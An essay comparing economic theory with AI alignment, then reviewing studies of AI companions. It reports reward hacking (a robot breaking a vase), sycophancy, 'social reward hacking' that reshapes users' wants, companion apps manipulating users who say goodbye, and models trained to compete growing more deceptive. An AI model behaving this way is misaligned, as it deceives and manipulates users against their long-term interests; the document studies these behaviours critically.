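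### Why contracts and rewards both have gaps

A contract sets what a worker receives for doing certain things, and a reward function does the same for an AI system. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield think both are incomplete for similar reasons.

| Reason | In a contract | In a reward function |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody can foresee everything | The agreement to deliver peas omits the hurricane | The reward for moving boxes omits a vase in the way |
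| Detail is expensive | Drafting more terms costs more than it saves | Developers stop adding special cases |
| Some things are out of reach | A court cannot verify a carer's patience | Developers do not know how to train a system to recognise it |
| People expect to learn more | Both sides plan to renegotiate | Developers plan to revise the reward |
| Someone gains by hiding information | A seller keeps quiet about a missing term | A system that would lose reward under a revision withholds information |

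The last parallel is the least certain because developers do not bargain with a system over its reward. But the other parallels are enough to support the main claim that mistakes in reward functions are routine and largely unavoidable.

They illustrate the problem with a robot that moves boxes across a room, an example from a 2016 paper by Dario Amodei and colleagues. Suppose the robot earns 1 point for each box and loses 0.1 points for every second it takes. If a vase is in its path, going round it would take 2 seconds and lose the robot 0.2 points. The robot knocks the vase over instead, because the reward function has no penalty for doing so.

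A removal worker paid by the box would still walk round a vase in her path, even if her contract didn't mention vases, because if she broke it she might have to pay for it, lose her job or feel ashamed. Law and custom add unwritten terms to her contract.

The developer could take away 10 points for each broken vase, but this would not protect a laptop on the floor. The penalty would also be wrong if the boxes held medical equipment that injured people needed at once. It might be right again if those people regarded the vase as sacred and believed that breaking it would make their recovery less likely. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield therefore want a system that can work out what a community would condemn in a new situation and that treats condemnation as a penalty, rather than a system with the community's norms written in by developers.

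This approach is promising for protecting vases but riskier for care. In a town where everyone expects daughters to give up their jobs to nurse their parents, such a system would count it as a harm when a daughter hired a nurse. Communities also have few rules about much of what matters between friends, such as when to phone and what to forgive.

The multitask problem, which gave the brothers a reason not to pay their mother's carer a bonus for each bath, also arises in AI. A developer can easily reward a self-driving car for arriving quickly, but not for letting other drivers into the lane. If the reward for speed is strong, the car may become less cooperative. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield therefore suggest that a weaker reward for speed may be better, and that developers should sometimes leave an outcome out of the reward even though they can measure it.

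### Serving the operator or serving society

Another remedy from economics is to sell the whole project to the agent, as the taxi owner did by letting the driver keep the fares. Similarly, developers would reward an AI system for the final results instead of one narrow task. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield imagine a system that labels photographs on a social network. Its developers could also reward it for the size of the network and for avoiding bad publicity, so that an offensive label would lower its score.

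Such a system would serve the company better, but the company's interests may differ from everyone else's. Korinek and Balwit (2022), in *Aligned with Whom?*, therefore distinguish direct alignment, which means pursuing the operator's goals, from social alignment, which means taking into account everyone the system affects. In one of their examples, Mark builds a system that recommends posts to keep people on a social network, and it makes them more politically polarised. If this dismays Mark, he gave the system too narrow a goal, which is a failure of direct alignment. If he knows and carries on, the system is doing what he wants, but the polarisation is an externality and the failure is one of social alignment.

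Personal relationships can involve externalities of this kind too. Suppose a son has an AI system answer his mother's messages in his style. He gets exactly what he asked for, but his mother believes she is hearing from him. Making the system better at following his instructions would only make the deception more convincing.

In the ideal case, Korinek and Balwit would have a social welfare function weigh the mother's loss against his convenience. Since no society agrees on a complete ranking of outcomes, they settle for a partial one, limited to comparisons nearly everyone accepts. Nearly everyone would agree that the system should not trick the mother out of her savings, but people would agree much less about whether it may write her birthday greeting. A partial ranking can therefore rule out serious harm, but it leaves open many questions that come up between relatives and friends.

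### Six things an assistant could aim at

It is not obvious what an AI system should aim for, even when only one person's wishes are at stake. Gabriel compares six possible targets, which can lead to different responses when Maya, furious after a quarrel, asks an AI assistant to write a message ending her friendship with Priya.

| Target | What the assistant might do |
|---|---|
| Instructions | Write the message |
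| Intentions | Ask for an apology instead, if that is what Maya is really after |
| Revealed preferences | Suggest a phone call, because Maya has ended every earlier quarrel with one |
| Informed preferences | Find out whether Maya knows that Priya missed her party because she was in hospital |
| Interests | Consider whether Maya's life would go better with Priya in it |
| Values | Consider what Maya owes Priya as well |

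Economists infer revealed preferences from what people choose. Gabriel notes that these preferences are least informative about situations people rarely face, such as emergencies. The end of a twenty-year friendship would be another such situation. These preferences can also adapt to misfortune. A man who has been lonely for years may stop looking for company, and an assistant that learned only from his choices would infer that he likes being alone.

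Gabriel prefers to align AI with values, because principles can combine a person's wishes with limits on harming herself or others. But people disagree about values, so he thinks the main task is to find a fair way to choose principles that people with different moral beliefs could accept.

### The case against preferences

Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) argue in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* that most work on alignment relies too heavily on preferences. Developers often have a system infer a reward function from people's choices instead of writing one by hand. The usual method assumes that people tend to choose the option with the highest utility but sometimes make mistakes. In this model, the probability of choosing an option is proportional to exp(βU), where U is its utility and β is larger for people who make fewer mistakes. With two options, the odds of choosing the better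 one are exp(βD) to 1, where D is the difference in utility.

This formula cannot fit Priya's choice between a job abroad and staying near Maya. Suppose that, given two versions of the job, she would choose the one paying £500 more 99% of the time. The odds are 99 to 1, so exp(βD) is 99 for a difference of £500. Suppose also that she would choose the original job over staying half the time. The system would infer that the original job and staying have the same utility, so it would have to predict that she would choose the job over staying 99% of the time if it paid £500 more. But she might still choose it only half the time.

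Zhi-Xuan and colleagues point out that other models can represent such gaps, for example by giving each option several numbers or a range. So this is a good objection to using a single score, but not to using preferences.

A standard reward function also has trouble accounting for promises. It adds up a separate reward for each moment, and each reward depends only on the situation and action at that moment. A daughter who nurses her father this evening may do the same things whether or not she promised her mother to do so. The reward can reflect her promise only if the developer has included the promise in the description of the situation.

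Their more basic objection is that a preference is a thin concept, because it records that someone ranks one option above another but not why. If Maya turns down three invitations from an old friend, she may be bored with him or exhausted by work. In either case, a system with data only on her choices might stop reminding her of his birthday. Thick concepts, such as loyalty and kindness, both describe and evaluate an action. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest that people often judge options by several such standards, weigh them against each other as far as they can, and then decide. The weighing may leave some options unranked.

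They would therefore align each AI system with standards that suit its role and that the people affected should negotiate and agree on. They still accept learning a reward from people's choices for narrow tasks where people are willing to trade one value against another. For example, a route planner can reasonably learn how much time Maya would give up to avoid a toll.

Even if people agree only to standards they prefer, as a defender of preferences could reply, agreeing that a standard suits a role is different from wanting someone to follow it at every moment. Maya may want her assistant to say the quarrel was all Priya's fault, and still agree that a good assistant should not say so without knowing what happened.

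### Thick models of value

*Full-Stack Alignment* (Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, December 2025) extends this criticism to institutions. It describes how a person's wish for meaningful connection becomes a count of daily users for a social network, then advertising views, then quarterly revenue. Each measure leaves out more of what the person wanted. The paper proposes aligning AI systems and the institutions around them at the same time.

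They also doubt that written principles are enough. A system told to be helpful might give a student the answers to a take-home exam, refuse, or explain the ideas behind the questions, and the instruction does not settle which is right. People asked to write down their values may offer slogans such as "Family Values", which can express political loyalty more than anything they would consider when making a choice.

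Their alternative is what they call thick models of value. These set rules for what can count as a value or a norm without deciding which ones people should hold, rather as grammar limits what counts as a sentence without deciding what people say. They describe four kinds of rule, which a model can combine:

- A value must be part of living well and not just a means to something else. Being open with a friend could count, but acquiring wealth would not.
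- A value or norm must have a connection to real situations and practices. A norm of visiting sick friends would need a community that accepts it.
- It must pass some basic test of fitness, such as remaining useful from many people's points of view or being something people could justify to each other.
- It must improve on an earlier value, for example by correcting an omission. Someone torn between honesty and tact might come to see both as parts of respect, which helps explain when each should come first.

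The most developed example is moral graph elicitation, a method by Oliver Klingefjord and colleagues. They asked people how ChatGPT should respond to a Christian girl who is considering an abortion. A language model interviewed each participant about what they would pay attention to when choosing a response. Some participants at first wanted ChatGPT to tell her not to have an abortion, because of the Bible, but came to focus on whether she could talk to mentors with more life experience. Participants then judged which of two values would be wiser to follow in that situation. The researchers combined these judgments into a graph to identify the values the group considered wisest.

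In a representative sample of Americans, 89% agreed that the process and its result were fair, even if their own value did not win. This is encouraging for such a divisive question, but it measures approval of a procedure. The method does not include turning the winning values into ChatGPT's responses, so the figure does not show that an AI system would give better advice. The interviewer could also have led people towards its own suggestions.

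Edelman and colleagues describe thick models as "still mostly theoretical". Their open questions include whether values collected this way can guide an AI system to behave as users would endorse, whether it would do so reliably in different contexts, and how to tell real moral help from subtle manipulation. A trial could address the first two. Researchers could randomly assign people assistants based on preference ratings, written principles or a moral graph, and have them ask the assistants about problems that none of the three covers directly. Some months later, the researchers could ask the users, and perhaps their friends, whether the advice had served what the users cared about.

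Thick models also need somebody to choose the rules. Edelman and colleagues criticise economists for bringing in moral judgments from outside the theory when they try to clean up preferences, for instance by ignoring choices made under addiction. Their own rules involve such judgments too, though they make them openly. For example, a rule that excludes wealth as a mere means could leave out something a father values in itself, if earning money for his children is how he loves them, even though the rule seems reasonable.

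Edelman and colleagues also suggest a remedy for markets, in which an AI intermediary could bargain for thousands of consumers and pay companies according to how much their customers' lives improved by the customers' own standards. This could give a company a reason to help people see their friends. But if the intermediary judged friendship by a monthly questionnaire, the company would gain from better answers whether or not anyone's friendships had improved, which is the multitask problem again. Edelman and colleagues acknowledge that they still need measures that resist such manipulation.

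### Courtesy as a transaction

Other researchers want to apply economics to alignment more widely. *Alignment as Institutional Design* (Chai, 2026) adopts the economist Steven Cheung's view that the distinction between market and non-market dealings is misleading. On this view, courtesy, custom and moral intuition allocate things just as prices do, and people rely on them when setting a price would cost too much. For example, a child who smiles and gets a sweet has made a transaction without a price.

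Chai applies this idea to the internal design of an AI system. Five modules, responsible for exploration, reasoning, knowledge, rules and adaptation, would compete for computing resources. If some of them invented an answer that contradicted the system's stored facts, other modules would penalize them, and they would receive fewer resources in future. Honesty would then be the least penalized strategy. Chai reports no experiments, and accepts that the least penalized strategy might instead be to produce bland answers that commit to nothing. He also grants that the design cannot determine which values to build in.

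Cheung is right that customs allocate help. In many groups of friends, whoever got help moving house last year is expected to carry boxes this year. But a parent who gives a smiling child a sweet takes the smile as a sign of delight. The parent would enjoy the smile less if the child had learned to smile only for sweets, so the reason for the smile matters as well as the exchange. Calling the exchange a transaction also does not make the welfare theorems apply, because smiles have no prices and are not bought from a budget.

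### Redistribution when AI can change what people want

*Post-AGI Economies* (Perrier, June 2026) keeps closer to the original mathematics. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that can match people across most intellectual work. Perrier considers an economy in which some AI systems are so capable that the institutions governing them cannot reliably check them and respond. He proves that the standard proof of the second welfare theorem would then need seven conditions, and that meeting all seven would not guarantee the theorem's result.

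One condition is that after the government redistributes wealth and before people trade, nobody changes their preferences without paying for it. Suppose the government has given Ann 1 kilo of rice and 7 of beans, and Ben the reverse, expecting them to trade until each has 4 kilos of rice and 4 of beans. Before they do, an AI system persuades Ben to care three times as much about rice, so he now ranks bundles by 3 ln x + ln y. At the old price of 1, he wants to spend three-quarters of his budget of 8 on rice, which buys 6 kilos. Ann still wants 4, so together they want 10 kilos when there are only 8. The price can adjust until supply equals demand, but the outcome will not be the one the government intended. Someone also has to decide whether to judge that outcome by Ben's old preferences or his new ones.

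This is a stronger version of the worry about preference pollution. The system has changed the standard economists would normally use to judge whether it harmed Ben.

Another of Perrier's conditions concerns non-fungible rights. He calls a right non-fungible if no quantity of goods would leave a person exactly as well off, by her own preferences, after the right changed. The law then has to protect the right directly, because no payment can fully compensate for the change. Something can be irreplaceable without being non-fungible, as the dead father's watch was, since £900 could still leave the son equally content. Perrier's remaining conditions cover matters such as whether AI systems count as having welfare, which ranking to use when a system's choices fit no single ranking, and whether officials can verify the outcome.

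The rights he has in mind protect people's autonomy rather than their friendships, and his remedy would only partly work for friendship. A government can give nursing home residents the right to receive visitors, but it can't make anyone want to visit them.

### Prices emerge from trade, but rewards are designed

When frost damages the strawberry crop, the price rises without anyone deciding that it should, and it falls again after a good harvest. A reward function stays the same until its developers change it, even if the world changes. Hayek's objection to central planning applies more directly to a reward function than to a market, because developers, like central planners, must gather knowledge that is scattered among many people.

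Developers reduce this problem by basing the reward on people's judgments. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare a system's answers, and developers train a second model to predict which answers people will prefer. The system then learns to produce answers that this model scores highly. But unlike a shopper who loses her own money on bad strawberries, a person who approves bad advice about someone else's friendship doesn't bear the loss if the friendship ends.

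A missing price can also do less damage than a gap in a reward function, because people who trade have motives besides money. The nurse turned down an extra shift to have dinner with her children, although the dinner had no price. If a robot learns only from a reward that leaves out the vase, nothing leads it to spare the vase. This difference is the most important weakness in the comparison, and it suggests that aligning AI is harder than making markets work.

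Alignment may be easier in another respect, because an employer has to hire carers with goals of their own, whereas a developer can try to give a system the right goals from the start. Korinek and Balwit think this contrast is less sharp than it looks, since parents and managers also try to shape what people want, and programmers have to work within the limits of their software.

Unlike prices, AI systems can also take instructions in words. In 2022 Korinek and Balwit expected AI systems to have trouble with ambiguity, as when Tim tells his phone to "call Jon" at 11 p.m. and it wakes his boss instead of reaching his brother Jonathan. That expectation is now out of date. Edelman and colleagues describe modern language models as remarkably good at interpreting instructions, and such a model would probably avoid the vase without a special rule. But a system that interprets an instruction correctly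 may still not follow it. Edelman and colleagues point out that current systems sometimes flatter users to please them. So a system might be able to describe the honest advice a good friend would give Maya, but still give her the advice most likely to win her approval.

### An assistant has to respond somehow

A market for bread can work well whether or not Maya forgives Priya, and neither the baker nor the people who tax flour need an opinion on whether she should. Markets do affect friendships, for example when overtime pays enough that someone works instead of spending the evening with a friend, but the friends can still decide for themselves what the friendship is worth.

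When Maya asks an AI assistant about the quarrel, the assistant does not have this option, because advice, a question or a refusal to answer could each change what she does next. Leaving friendship out of the reward function would not make the assistant neutral either, because its response would then depend on whatever else it had learned, such as how to keep a conversation going.

The assistant may still be able to help without settling how much a friendship is worth, or whether Raz or Chang is right about comparing friendship with money. If Priya asks whether to take the job abroad, it can ask what she would miss and how often she could visit, and leave the decision to her.

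This becomes harder when the assistant acts for someone instead of advising her. Suppose Maya lets it manage her diary, and it has to answer an offer of £120 for an extra shift on an evening she usually spends with a friend. Whether it accepts or declines, it has chosen between the money and the friend for her. It could ask her first, but if it asked about every evening, she might as well keep the diary herself. If it learned from her past answers instead, it would need some way to notice that this week is different because her friend's husband is dying.

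## Trials and usage data on AI companions and competing AI systems

Companies now sell AI systems that people can talk to in place of a friend. Character.AI users chat with fictional characters, mentors or romantic partners, and Replika gives each user their own companion. The argument about the hired friend suggests that nobody can buy affection this way, but people can get friendly conversation, and researchers can test whether it does them good.

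Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, surveyed 2,028 British adults. A third had used AI for companionship, social interaction or emotional support in the past year, 8% did so every week and 4% every day. Most of these users turned to general-purpose chatbots such as ChatGPT rather than companion apps. Such conversations are a small part of how people use these chatbots. Phang, Lampe and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT*, analysed more than 3 million conversations and found that a small number of users accounted for a disproportionate share of the emotional ones. An average over all users could therefore hide large effects on those few.

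### Relief after a conversation

People often feel better straight away after talking to an AI companion, which is a good reason to choose one. *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (De Freitas, Uguralp and colleagues, 2024) compared chatbots with different instructions. According to Knowledge at Wharton, people felt significantly less lonely after talking to a friendly, empathetic chatbot for 15 minutes, and the improvement was about the same as for people who talked to another person. A chatbot that was helpful but not empathetic reduced loneliness a little, and a useless one had no effect. People who talked to the friendly chatbot every day for a week also reported feeling less lonely.

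The review *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) points out that the other person in that comparison was a stranger, so the result does not show that a chatbot is as good as a friend. The review also describes the relief as temporary, and temporary relief can recur every evening for a week without resolving the underlying problem.

UBC's *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* (2026) describes a longer trial, with 296 students in their first term at university. For two weeks, each texted another student, chatted with a supportive AI "friend" or wrote one sentence a day in a journal. Only those who texted another student became less lonely, and the chatbot did no better than the journal. This may be because students can look after each other, whereas a chatbot does not need looking after. But according to the review of AI companions, the pairs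 of students had met briefly beforehand, and the chatbot may not have remembered earlier conversations. Either could have put the chatbot at a disadvantage.

### The trial by MIT and OpenAI

*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports a four-week trial in which 981 people exchanged more than 300,000 messages with ChatGPT. The researchers, from MIT and OpenAI, randomly assigned each person to use text, a neutral voice or a more engaging voice, and to have conversations that were personal, non-personal or on any subject the person liked.

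These assignments made no significant difference to loneliness, emotional dependence on the chatbot or how much people socialised. Participants were slightly less lonely on average at the end than at the beginning, but every group used the chatbot, so there is no way to tell whether they would have become less lonely without it.

People who chose to use the chatbot more were lonelier, depended on it more, and spent less time with other people, whichever version they had. The researchers did not assign the amount of use, so this is a correlation. A woman whose flatmate has just moved out may talk to ChatGPT for longer because she is lonely. MIT Media Lab's *OpenAI Study Finds Links Between ChatGPT Use and Loneliness* reports that Fang was wary of people concluding that more use is necessarily harmful.

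### Asking people to start, or to stop

To test the effect of personal AI conversations, Fréget, Reshef and Senik (2026), in *Do Personal AI Conversations Reduce Loneliness?*, randomly assigned French adults to two groups. They asked one group to have at least one personal conversation a day for 28 days with an AI tool of their choice, while the other carried on as usual. The first group became lonelier, less satisfied with life and more depressed than the second, and ate dinner alone more often. *Talking to a bot might feel good in the moment* (Osmonbekov, 2026), published in *Fortune*, reports that the study had 12,365 participants and that those who talked to AI enjoyed the conversations but spent less time with friends and family.

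This is good evidence against prescribing AI conversation as a cure for loneliness. It is weaker evidence about people who seek out an AI companion, because they may gain more than people who talk to AI at a researcher's request. The harm may also have come from dwelling on personal matters every day rather than from talking to AI about them. Fréget told *Fortune* that some conversations might prolong rumination and leave people less inclined to go out. A third group that wrote about the same matters in a diary would have helped to separate the two explanations.

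Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, took AI away. They randomly assigned 625 regular ChatGPT users in the United States to give up AI assistants for either two weeks or one day, and blocked more than thirty such tools. Loneliness fell by about a tenth of a standard deviation more in the two-week group, a small effect. That group also saw more people in person. Their mood, wider well-being and time spent working did not change significantly.

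The participants knew what they had given up, and some may have expected to feel more sociable. But two weeks after the break ended, those who answered a further survey were still less lonely than the other group. Most participants (84.4%) said they used ChatGPT most often for practical tasks, so AI may affect friendships even when people don't use it as a friend.

The trial shows how a common measure of value can miss such effects. Economists sometimes estimate what a free product is worth to people by asking how much they would need to be paid to go without it. To join the trial, people had to be willing to give up AI for $40 a week. Suppose one of them would have refused anything less than $30. By this measure, she loses $30 of benefit each week without AI. If she also becomes less lonely, the measure reflects this only if she expected it. She could still be right to want AI back, because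 it may help her in ways that matter more to her than a small change in loneliness.

### Whether AI company replaces human company

Zhao and colleagues also asked the two-week group how their social lives had changed. In 7.7% of the answers, people said they had turned to others for help or company they would otherwise have sought from AI. For example, someone who cannot ask ChatGPT how to fix a spreadsheet may ask the colleague at the next desk, and the two may end up having lunch together. But 42.3% of the answers described little or no change.

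Studies of companion users have run for longer but are less conclusive about causes. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Living with AI Companions*, surveyed 1,182 Character.AI users and reached 439 of them again about a year later. People who used chatbots more intensively at the second survey spent less time with others in person, and those who spent less time with others had lower well-being. Both links were weak. Chatbot use one standard deviation more intensive went with 0.17 standard deviations less time with others, and one standard deviation less time with others went with well-being about 0.14 standard deviations lower. Multiplied together, these give a difference in well-being of only about 0.02 standard deviations.

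The researchers controlled for initial well-being, but they measured chatbot use and time with other people in the same later survey, so they could not tell which affected the other. For example, someone may have used Character.AI more because his friends had moved away. The 743 people who did not answer the later survey may also have fared differently from those who did.

*How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?* (2026) reports on a 12-month study of more than 2,000 adults in four Western countries. As Hedrih (2026) explains in PsyPost, loneliness may lead people to seek company from chatbots, which may then make them lonelier. If so, comparing lonely chatbot users with less lonely non-users would overstate the harm, but chatbots would still do some harm.

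None of these studies lasted much more than a year, so they cannot show what happens to someone who grows up with an AI companion or relies on one for a decade. They also mostly count contacts or hours. If Maya saw Priya less and her neighbours more, her total might stay the same, even though no number of neighbours could replace Priya.

Whether an AI companion replaces human contact also depends on whom the person would otherwise have talked to. A widower who cannot leave his flat may have few conversations for a chatbot to replace. Osmonbekov mentions a pilot programme in New York in which nearly 1,000 older adults used a chatbot and loneliness fell. A useful trial would recruit people with plenty of friends and people with almost none, offer a companion to a random half of each group, and follow everyone for several years. It should record how lonely they feel and whether their old friends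 still visit.

### Wanting it more and liking it less

Kirk and colleagues examined how people's wants change as they use a companion. In their trial, 2,028 adults talked to an AI model for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. The researchers altered the model's internal calculations to make it more or less "relationship-seeking". The most relationship-seeking version was warm, joked and claimed to have feelings, while the least was cold and formal.

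At first, people found the relationship-seeking versions 11 points more engaging on a scale from 0 to 100, but by the twentieth conversation the difference was only 4 points. People who had the relationship-seeking versions still felt sadder when their conversations ended, and were more inclined to seek AI companionship in future. Their emotional health and social health, which included loneliness, were no better than those of people with the colder versions. This is compatible with the French trial, because all the groups Kirk and colleagues compared here had talked to AI for a month.

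The researchers classified each person by whether their liking and wanting of the AI had risen or fallen. They found that 23% wanted the AI more while liking it less, and took this as a sign that dependence was forming. The figure is less alarming given that wanting rose for about 68% of people and liking fell for about 41%, so about 28% would have shown this pattern if the two changes were unrelated. The randomised comparison is more informative. The researchers estimated that one more person showed the pattern for every 23 who had a relationship-seeking version instead of a colder one, and for every 11 when the conversations were also about emotional subjects.

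The result matters for reinforcement learning from human feedback because people usually compare a system's answers after a single exchange, when warmth is most appealing. A system trained on those comparisons could become friendlier than its users want after a month.

### When the system changes the want

*Why human-AI relationships need socioaffective alignment* (Kirk, Gabriel and colleagues, 2025) had already made a theoretical case for this concern. Attempts to align an AI system usually start from a person's goals and check whether the system meets them, which assumes that the goals stay fixed during use. But a companion that talks to someone every day can change both what they want and how they judge what they get. The paper uses "socioaffective alignment" to mean aligning a system with its user's goals while taking this influence into account.

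Suppose a company rewards an AI companion for each minute people spend talking to it. A man who has just moved to a new town wants 20 minutes of conversation in the evening. Three months later he wants two hours, partly because the companion always agrees with him and his colleagues do not. The companion has satisfied his wants throughout and now earns six times the reward, but he may be worse off. Researchers call it "social reward hacking" when a system uses social cues to change a person's preferences or perceptions in a way that earns it reward at the expense of the person's long-term well-being. This can happen even if neither the company nor the system intends it.

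They describe three conflicts that can arise within one person. What he enjoys now may conflict with what is good for him later. He may find it hard to tell which wants are his own and which the system has given him. An AI's company may meet some of his need for other people while making him less able to cope with their disagreements and bad moods.

Friends also change what people want, so influence alone isn't enough to condemn a companion, just as it wasn't enough to condemn sellers. The researchers admit that it is hard to distinguish legitimate change from undue influence. They suggest helping users notice patterns they would not endorse if they were aware of them. This is close to George's idea of asking people which of their wants they would rather not have. But the man's answer may depend on when somebody asks him, because after three months of the companion agreeing with him, he might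 honestly prefer it to his colleagues.

A break from AI might help a user judge it better. Two weeks after the trial by Zhao and colleagues, people who had gone without AI for longer reported using it less than the other group and feeling a greater sense of autonomy. However, ChatGPT's records showed no significant difference in use, so the people who took the longer break may have changed their view of AI more than their habits.

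### Pressure at goodbye

Some companions make it harder to leave a conversation. De Freitas and two colleagues tested this in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (2025). They had a language model pose as a human user on six apps and, after four exchanges, send a farewell such as "I think I'll log off now". They collected 200 replies to these farewells from each app and sorted the manipulative ones into six types. Some companions implied that the user was hurting them by leaving. Others pressed the user to answer another question, or carried on as if the user had not said goodbye.

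One of the six apps, a wellness app, never gave manipulative replies, but on average more than a third of the replies in the other five were manipulative. In experiments, such replies kept participants talking longer, mainly out of curiosity or anger rather than enjoyment. A company that measures success by time spent in the app would count those longer conversations as a success. The study does not establish whether companies planned the replies or the replies emerged from training, but the wellness app shows that a companion app can let users leave without manipulating them.

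### Training models to win customers

Competition might push companies towards such tactics. El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, tested a related idea by training language models to win sales, votes and social media attention. Writers on AI use "Moloch", the name of an ancient god said to have received child sacrifices, for competition that makes everyone worse off.

In the sales task, a model wrote two advertisements for the same product. Another language model played twenty customers with different personalities, who each read both advertisements and chose one. El and Zou then trained the first model on the advertisement that most customers preferred. In a second version, the model also learned to predict the customers' reasons. The other tasks used news articles and candidates' biographies in the same way.

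The table shows results from the second version for two small models, Qwen and Llama. The gain is the number of percentage points by which the trained model's win rate against the untrained model exceeded 50%. The last two columns give the share of messages that another language model judged to contain misrepresentation (for sales) or disinformation (for the other tasks).

| Task | Model | Gain | Before training | After training |
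|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | Qwen | 0.5 | 0.9% | 1.3% |
| Sales | Llama | 5.9 | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| Elections | Qwen | 3.0 | 5.7% | 7.2% |
| Elections | Llama | 4.9 | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Social media | Qwen | 7.5 | 1.7% | 4.8% |
| Social media | Llama | 2.4 | 7.8% | 5.5% |

Deception rose in five of the six cases, even though El and Zou had told the models to stay truthful, and fell in the sixth, Llama's disinformation on social media. Deception remained uncommon. The paper's summary makes the trade-off look neater than it was by combining results from different training runs. It pairs a 6.3% increase in sales from one run with a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing from another, in which misleading advertisements increased by about three in a thousand. Its election figures come from different models. Only the social media figures, a 7.5% gain in engagement and a 188.6% rise in disinformation, come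 from the same run.

El and Zou also showed people pairs of sales messages from the trained and untrained Llama. People preferred the trained model's message in 520 of 925 cases, or 56.2%, which is close to the simulated result. This is evidence that the training made the messages more persuasive to real people, but it does not show that false claims caused the preference.

The simulated customers saw only the advertisements, not the product descriptions behind them, so they could not catch a false claim. They also could not return a disappointing product or leave a bad review. The experiment therefore resembles a market in which buyers cannot tell good products from faulty ones, where the first welfare theorem does not guarantee a good outcome. Competition might be less likely to correct this problem for companions than for headphones, because buyers of headphones soon find out whether the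 advertisement was true, while someone who pays for a companion may never learn how many evenings he would otherwise have spent with friends. Nobody has yet tested this by training companions to compete for real users over several months.

### Rules on companion products

Governments have begun to regulate companions without waiting for such a trial. A California law in force since January 2026 requires companies that run companion apps to remind users they know are minors, at least every three hours, that they are talking to AI and should take a break. China's rules on humanlike AI services took effect on 15 July 2026. The South China Morning Post reported that month that the Chinese technology companies ByteDance and Alibaba would disable humanlike custom agents ahead of the rules. The draft rules, which China's internet regulator published in December 2025, told companies to remind people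 to pause after two hours of continuous use, not to obstruct anyone who wanted to leave, and not to make replacing social interaction a design goal.

A rule against obstructing people who want to leave has the best support, because users have already chosen to go when they say goodbye. It is also easy to enforce, since an inspector could repeat the farewell test that De Freitas and his colleagues used.

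The case for timed reminders is weaker. Heavy users did worse in the MIT and OpenAI trial, but they may have been lonelier to begin with. In the trial by Zhao and colleagues, the benefit of giving up AI did not depend on how long people usually spent on it each day. People who had had a ChatGPT account for longer benefited more, but a timer would not measure that. Those people mostly used AI for practical tasks, however, and reminders might work differently for someone who talks to a companion late into the night.

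A ban on designing products to replace social interaction targets the most serious concern, but a regulator would have to prove the company's intent. A company could also obey the ban and still leave its users with less human contact. For example, people asked ChatGPT questions they would otherwise have asked a colleague, even without treating it as a friend.
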